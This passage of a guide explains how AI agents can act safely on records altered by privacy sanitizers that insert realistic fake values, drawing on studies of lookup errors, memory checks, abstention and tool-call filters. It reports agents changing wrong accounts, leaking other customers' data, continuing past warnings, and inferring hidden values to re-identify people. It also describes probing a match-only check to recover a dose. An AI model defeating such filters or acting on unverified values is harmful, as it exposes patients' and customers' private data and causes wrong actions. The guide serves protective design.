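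| 2 | Apply a rule that fits the use | Experiments on looking people up, partial evidence on drafting and calculating, advice for the rest |
| 3 | Check the value if a mistake would cost more than the check | Decision theory, and experiments with outdated memories |
| 4 | If no check is possible, pass a reference, ask a person, or stop | Experiments on references and on agents that fail to stop, advice for the rest |

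### Step one: find out whether a sanitizer sits upstream

An agent usually can't tell from a conversation that a sanitizer has changed it. Jathanna designed SurrogateShield so that users notice no difference, and the conversation history it sends to the model contains only surrogates. Sanitizers can also change data that no user typed, such as the results of tool calls. *PII guardrails for .NET applications*, a developer's tutorial, shows how to filter these results as well as the user's message and the model's reply. In one example, a customer lookup returns an email address, a phone number and a Social Security number, and the model sees only tags, whereas with surrogates it would have seen what looked like an ordinary customer record.

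The person or company that runs the agent has to list which fields the sanitizer changes in each source. If Margaret Ellis's hospital lists people's names, dates and doses, her assistant can rely on the drug name but should treat the dose as unknown. It shouldn't assume the dose is fake, because sanitizers leave some real values unchanged.

If the operator doesn't know, a few signs can help:

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
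|---|---|---|
| A second source disagrees | The record gives 5 mg of warfarin, a clinic letter 3 mg | The doctor changed the dose |
| Stock names keep appearing | Six of 40 patients are called John Smith | The name is common |
| The postcode doesn't match the city | A Leeds address has a Bristol postcode | Somebody made a typing error |
| The value comes from a reserved range | An email address ends in example.com | Somebody copied it from a manual |

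Simple generators are known to produce mismatched postcodes. According to the documentation for the Ruby version of Faker, a generated postcode "may or may not be a valid zip for locale".

A sign of replacement is good evidence that a value is fake, but a value without one could easily be fake too. Suppose half of 1,000 addresses are fake, and the postcode doesn't match the rest of the address in 20% of the fake ones and 1% of the real ones. Of the 105 addresses with a mismatched postcode, 100 (95%) are fake. Of the other 895, 400 (45%) are fake, only slightly below the original 50%. If the sanitizer copies whole addresses from a directory, the fake postcodes always match, so an address with a matching postcode still has about a 50% chance of being fake.

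*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on one record when a second record fits the same description. It proves that if nothing the agent can read differs between two situations, the agent will act equally often in both until it asks a question. The same reasoning applies to a real value and a perfect surrogate. A prompt that urges caution can make the agent act less often on surrogates, but the agent will also act less often on real values, by the same amount.

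### Step two: choose a rule for the use

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Drafting text | Copy the value exactly and draw no conclusions from it |
| Calculating | Give the formula, or let software that holds the real value do the calculation |
| Looking someone up | Have the database match a second detail before it returns a record |
| Writing to a record | Save only the fields that the task is meant to change |
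| Sending or paying | Use a recipient and amount that trusted software has restored or a person has confirmed |

The assistant can sign Ellis's letter "Joan Whitaker", but it shouldn't add that she lives in Bristol. The evidence for this rule and the next comes from Liu and colleagues' comparison of removed and replaced details.

When the task is a calculation, the assistant can safely tell Ellis to multiply her daily dose in milligrams by 28 to get the number of 1 mg tablets, because the formula works for any dose. It shouldn't tell her to order 140 tablets, because the dose behind that number may have been replaced.

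The rule for looking people up has the best evidence. Zhao and colleagues took 87 customer-service tasks from a standard test and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. They then ran 13 older agents with different versions of the lookup tool. The simulated customers knew their own street and gave it if asked:

| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
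|---|---|---|---|
| The right customer, with no second one in the database | | | 66.0% |
| The first match, which was the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the customer's street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations when the lookup returned the other customer first. Hiding part of the street caused a different leak, which the table leaves out. The agent named the other customer's street while asking which address was right in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where it could have done so.

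The zeros in the last row follow from the tool's design, so the useful result is that the extra check didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. The check should also help with surrogates. If a filter picks the name "Joan Whitaker" and a street separately, the pair will rarely match a real customer, so the lookup will usually return nothing. But if the filter copies another customer's whole identity, both details will match, so the check won't catch the replacement.

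An agent that edits a record should send back only what it changed, because a fake value elsewhere in the record could overwrite the real one. Cursor's agents, for example, saved [REDACTED] over working code. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in Ellis's notes should send only the corrected words, not the whole record with its fake dose. The hospital's software can enforce this by rejecting changes to any field other than the notes.

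The rule for sending and paying is advice, based on the risk that a fake phone or account number belongs to a real person. The safest way to follow it is to restore the original value at the tool call, as described earlier.

### Step three: decide when to check

Let p be the chance that the value is fake, L the loss from acting on a fake, and c the cost of checking. The basic rule is to check if

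p × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to place an order, and there is a 2% chance that the delivery address is fake. A mistake would cost $500, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $500 = $10. Checking the address costs $2, so the agent should check. If the shop would refund $450 of a misdirected order, the expected loss would be 0.02 × $50 = $1, and the agent should place the order without checking.

Suppose the agent is about to send $20,000 to an account number that has a 2% chance of being fake, and nobody can reverse the transfer. The expected loss is $400, so the agent shouldn't send the money without checking the account number. Some irreversible harms, such as the harm from a wrong dose of warfarin, can't sensibly be given a dollar value. For these, the operator can set a rule that the agent must always check the value and stop if it can't.

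The basic rule assumes that checks are always right and that giving up costs nothing. Suppose that giving up on the $500 order costs $50, for example because a customer goes elsewhere:

| Check on the $500 order | What it saves on average, before its own cost |
|---|---|
| Always right, and giving up costs nothing | $10.00 |
| Always right, and giving up costs $50 | $9.00 |
| Right 90% of the time, and giving up costs $50 | $3.20 |
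| Compares the address with another copy from the same sanitizer | $0 |

In the third row, the check misses 10% of the fakes, which costs an average of $1 per order. It also raises alarms on 11.6% of orders. Most of these alarms are false, and together they cost another $5.80 per order, bringing the total to $6.80 instead of $10. In the last row, consistent mapping has put the same fake in both copies, so they always agree, and a useful check would have to use a source that the sanitizer hasn't changed.

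A check is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does. If the sanitizer replaces every dose, a dose of 5 mg must be fake, so the agent should go straight to step four. An imperfect check can also be pointless when the possible loss is very large. After a check that is right 90% of the time confirms an account number, the number still has a 0.23% chance of being fake. On an irreversible $30,000 transfer, that is an expected loss of about $68, which is more than the $50 cost of giving up, so the agent should decline the transfer or find a better check.

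*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds these ideas into AMV-Guard, software that decides whether an agent should re-check something it remembers. Its example is an address saved sixty days ago, which is good enough for posting printed documents but not for posting something valuable. When the memory and the action stayed the same and only the possible loss from a mistake changed, AMV-Guard re-checked the memory in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It took no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss took harmful actions in 64.2% of them. In a separate test with different simulated apps, 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action. All these tests used outdated memories, which, like surrogates, look normal but are wrong.

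Software should apply the rule, because models don't apply it reliably. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes 74 decisions about whether to pay for a test of an unreliable source. In the 42 where testing was the better choice, models sometimes skipped the test or tested the wrong source.

### Step four: when no check is possible

The best option is often to pass a reference instead of the value, because the agent then doesn't need to know whether the value it saw was real. Ellis's assistant saw a dose of 5 mg, but it could send a pharmacy tool the reference `patient-p1/daily-dose`. If the hospital has authorised the tool, it would look up the real dose of 3 mg.

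Agents can work well with replacements for file paths and passwords. *SlotGuard* replaces private file paths with references that keep the file type and part of the folder structure, and replaces passwords with fakes that only trusted software can exchange for the originals. On 200 tasks, four models succeeded 89.5–100% of the time with these replacements, compared with 93.5–100% with the original values and 2.5% with generic redaction. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes an agent that named a service and completed an authenticated request without holding the key. The researchers tested this only on their own account.

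If no tool can accept a reference, the agent can ask a person who knows the real value. The question must bypass any filter that restores values. Suppose the assistant asks Ellis, "Is your dose 5 mg?" The filter changes this to "Is your dose 3 mg?" before she reads it, and she truthfully answers yes. If she types "3 mg" instead, the filter changes it to "5 mg" before the assistant reads it. Either way, the assistant takes her answer as confirmation of the fake dose. A form that sends her answer directly to the hospital's software avoids this.

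The agent also has to ask a question whose answer will resolve its doubt. When the two newest models in Zhao and colleagues' customer-service test warned that they might have the wrong account, they still made ten changes to it after an answer that didn't show which of the two customers was meant, but none after an answer that did.

The agent should ask a person only when the answer is worth the interruption. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weighs the expected benefit of each question against the effort of answering it. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules.

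If nobody can answer, the agent should stop and report which field it couldn't verify and which steps it has already taken. Requiring a status declaration, as in the tool-failure tests, can make the report easier for software to detect. Agents are poor at stopping when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which meant that the agent should complete one and decline the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. When the reason to stop was conflicting evidence, such as a file and a register that gave different versions of a document, the average was 28%.

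Some failures involved a problem that the agent could discover only while working. In 74% of these, the agent had seen the warning in a tool's reply and carried on. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent should therefore finish its checks before the first step it can't undo. The models in this test date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

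### Why the agent shouldn't recover the hidden value

Agents can sometimes work out what a filter has hidden. If Ellis's pharmacy record shows that she buys 84 warfarin tablets of 1 mg every 28 days, her assistant can infer that she takes 3 mg a day. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) studies agents that combine anonymised traces to guess who somebody is. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) warns that agents with web search can do this by cross-referencing the details that remain in a text.

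If the agent guesses the real value correctly, it defeats the filter, because that value then enters the model's context and possibly its logs, memory and later tool calls. A wrong guess adds another unmarked fake, and the agent can't tell whether its guess was right. For instance, if Ellis had missed some doses, a guess based on the pharmacy record would be wrong.

A badly designed tool for checking a value can also let an agent recover the real one. For example, a hospital tool could answer only "match" or "no match" when an assistant submits a dose. If the possible doses run from 0.5 to 20 mg in half-milligram steps, there are 40 of them. The tool should allow only one attempt, because an assistant that could keep trying would find the real dose within 40.

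### What software can enforce at the tool call

An operator can put software between the agent and its tools to inspect each call before it runs. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to keep each value in a call, hide it or ask the user about it, based on where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the tool should receive it. If the value matches nothing in the user's request, the user's profile, earlier tool results or retrieved text, the system treats it as a guess and withholds it.

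Fu and Fu tested ArguShield with four models on 120 travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. In ordinary tasks, agents without ArguShield sent 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about, and in high-risk tasks they sent 76%. ArguShield reduced these figures to 9% and 6%. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced them at least as much but lowered task success to between 48% and 87%, depending on the model and the type of task. With ArguShield, task success averaged 97% when a simulated user approved every request and 93% when the user refused them all. Real people might misunderstand the requests or approve them without reading them.

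The test covered private values leaving the agent, and ArguShield would need another rule to stop fake ones. Ellis's surrogate dose of 5 mg matches a result from the hospital's own tool, so the software would trace it to a legitimate source. The operator could add a rule that marks every unlabelled value from a sanitized source as "ask".

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) rewrites values that an agent sends to other services. In the paper's example, someone asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital, and the agent sends the hospital's full address to a weather service. ToolMinimize changes the address to "New York, NY", which is all the service needs. It can also delete a value, shorten it, or replace it with a synthetic one such as user@example.com.

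With three older models, this reduced Li and Xu's measure of privacy exposure by 81–92%. But a valid rewritten call can still fail. In 16 of 20 complete runs, the result was equivalent to the original. The other four were map requests, and the software had removed addresses needed for the map.

ToolMinimize inserts synthetic values, so it is also a sanitizer, placed after the agent instead of before it. If it replaces the address in an email call with user@example.com, the agent may wrongly report that it has written to Ellis's clinic. The software should tell the agent about every change that could affect the result. By default, ToolMinimize blocks the call when its rewriting fails, but an operator can have it ask the user or send the original call instead. Blocking or asking is safer when an action depends on a value that may be fake.

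Simpler checks test only whether a call is well formed. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) used such checks to catch 95.8% of invalid computer commands, while wrongly flagging 10% of valid ones. These checks would miss a surrogate, because it is well formed. Althoubi's policy of refusing when unsure is more relevant. In a test of software that applies edits to files, this policy let one mistake go unnoticed in 8,320 trials.

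### What the operator has to do

The operator should tell the agent exactly what the sanitizer does. Deußer and colleagues found that a general notice may not be enough. A more useful notice would be: "The filter replaces patient names, dates and doses with realistic fakes. Drug names are real. Do not calculate with a dose; pass its reference to the pharmacy tool."

The notice should go in the tool's reply, next to the data. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel a reservation when two fitted the name but the search returned only one. The figures below are for the three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

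| Where the agent could read that other reservations might match | Cancelled the one it saw |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 93–100% |
| In the tool's description | 38–81% |
| In the search result | 3–14% |

The 36 older agents acted in about 80% of runs in all three cases. The note in the search result also stopped the newest models from acting when only one reservation existed, so a vague warning on every reply could prevent useful work. Naming the affected fields should reduce this problem, but nobody has tested it with surrogates.

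The operator should also test the agent on sanitized data. *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes teams that test an agent on real data and then run it on redacted data. An agent that passes such a test may still be unable to tell whether a user's login email matches the one on her bill, because the filter has given the same address two different placeholders. The damage is hard to predict without a test. Deußer and colleagues found no significant link between the drop in a model's score and the prompt's length or number of names, and most models scored higher on one test of truthfulness.

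Finally, the operator can plant known fakes and count how many get through. *SlotGuard* used a similar method to measure leaks, planting 852 passwords and keys in 200 simulated sessions. A simpler filter leaked 23.5% of them because some were split up or embedded in longer text. A search for exact copies can miss such cases.

To test for surrogates, a hospital could create 300 invented patients with a known real dose and a known fake one, and run the agent in a copy of its systems that can't send real messages or orders. If a patient's real dose is 3 mg and the planted fake is 7.5 mg, the hospital should search the resulting records, messages and orders for both 7.5 and 210, the number of 1 mg tablets that the fake dose would require for 28 days. The result is

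escape rate = tasks in which a fake, or a result based on one, got through / all tasks with a planted fake

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true escape rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 tasks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

An agent that refuses every task would also let no fake doses through. The hospital should therefore run the same 300 tasks with real doses clearly marked as real and count how many the agent completes.
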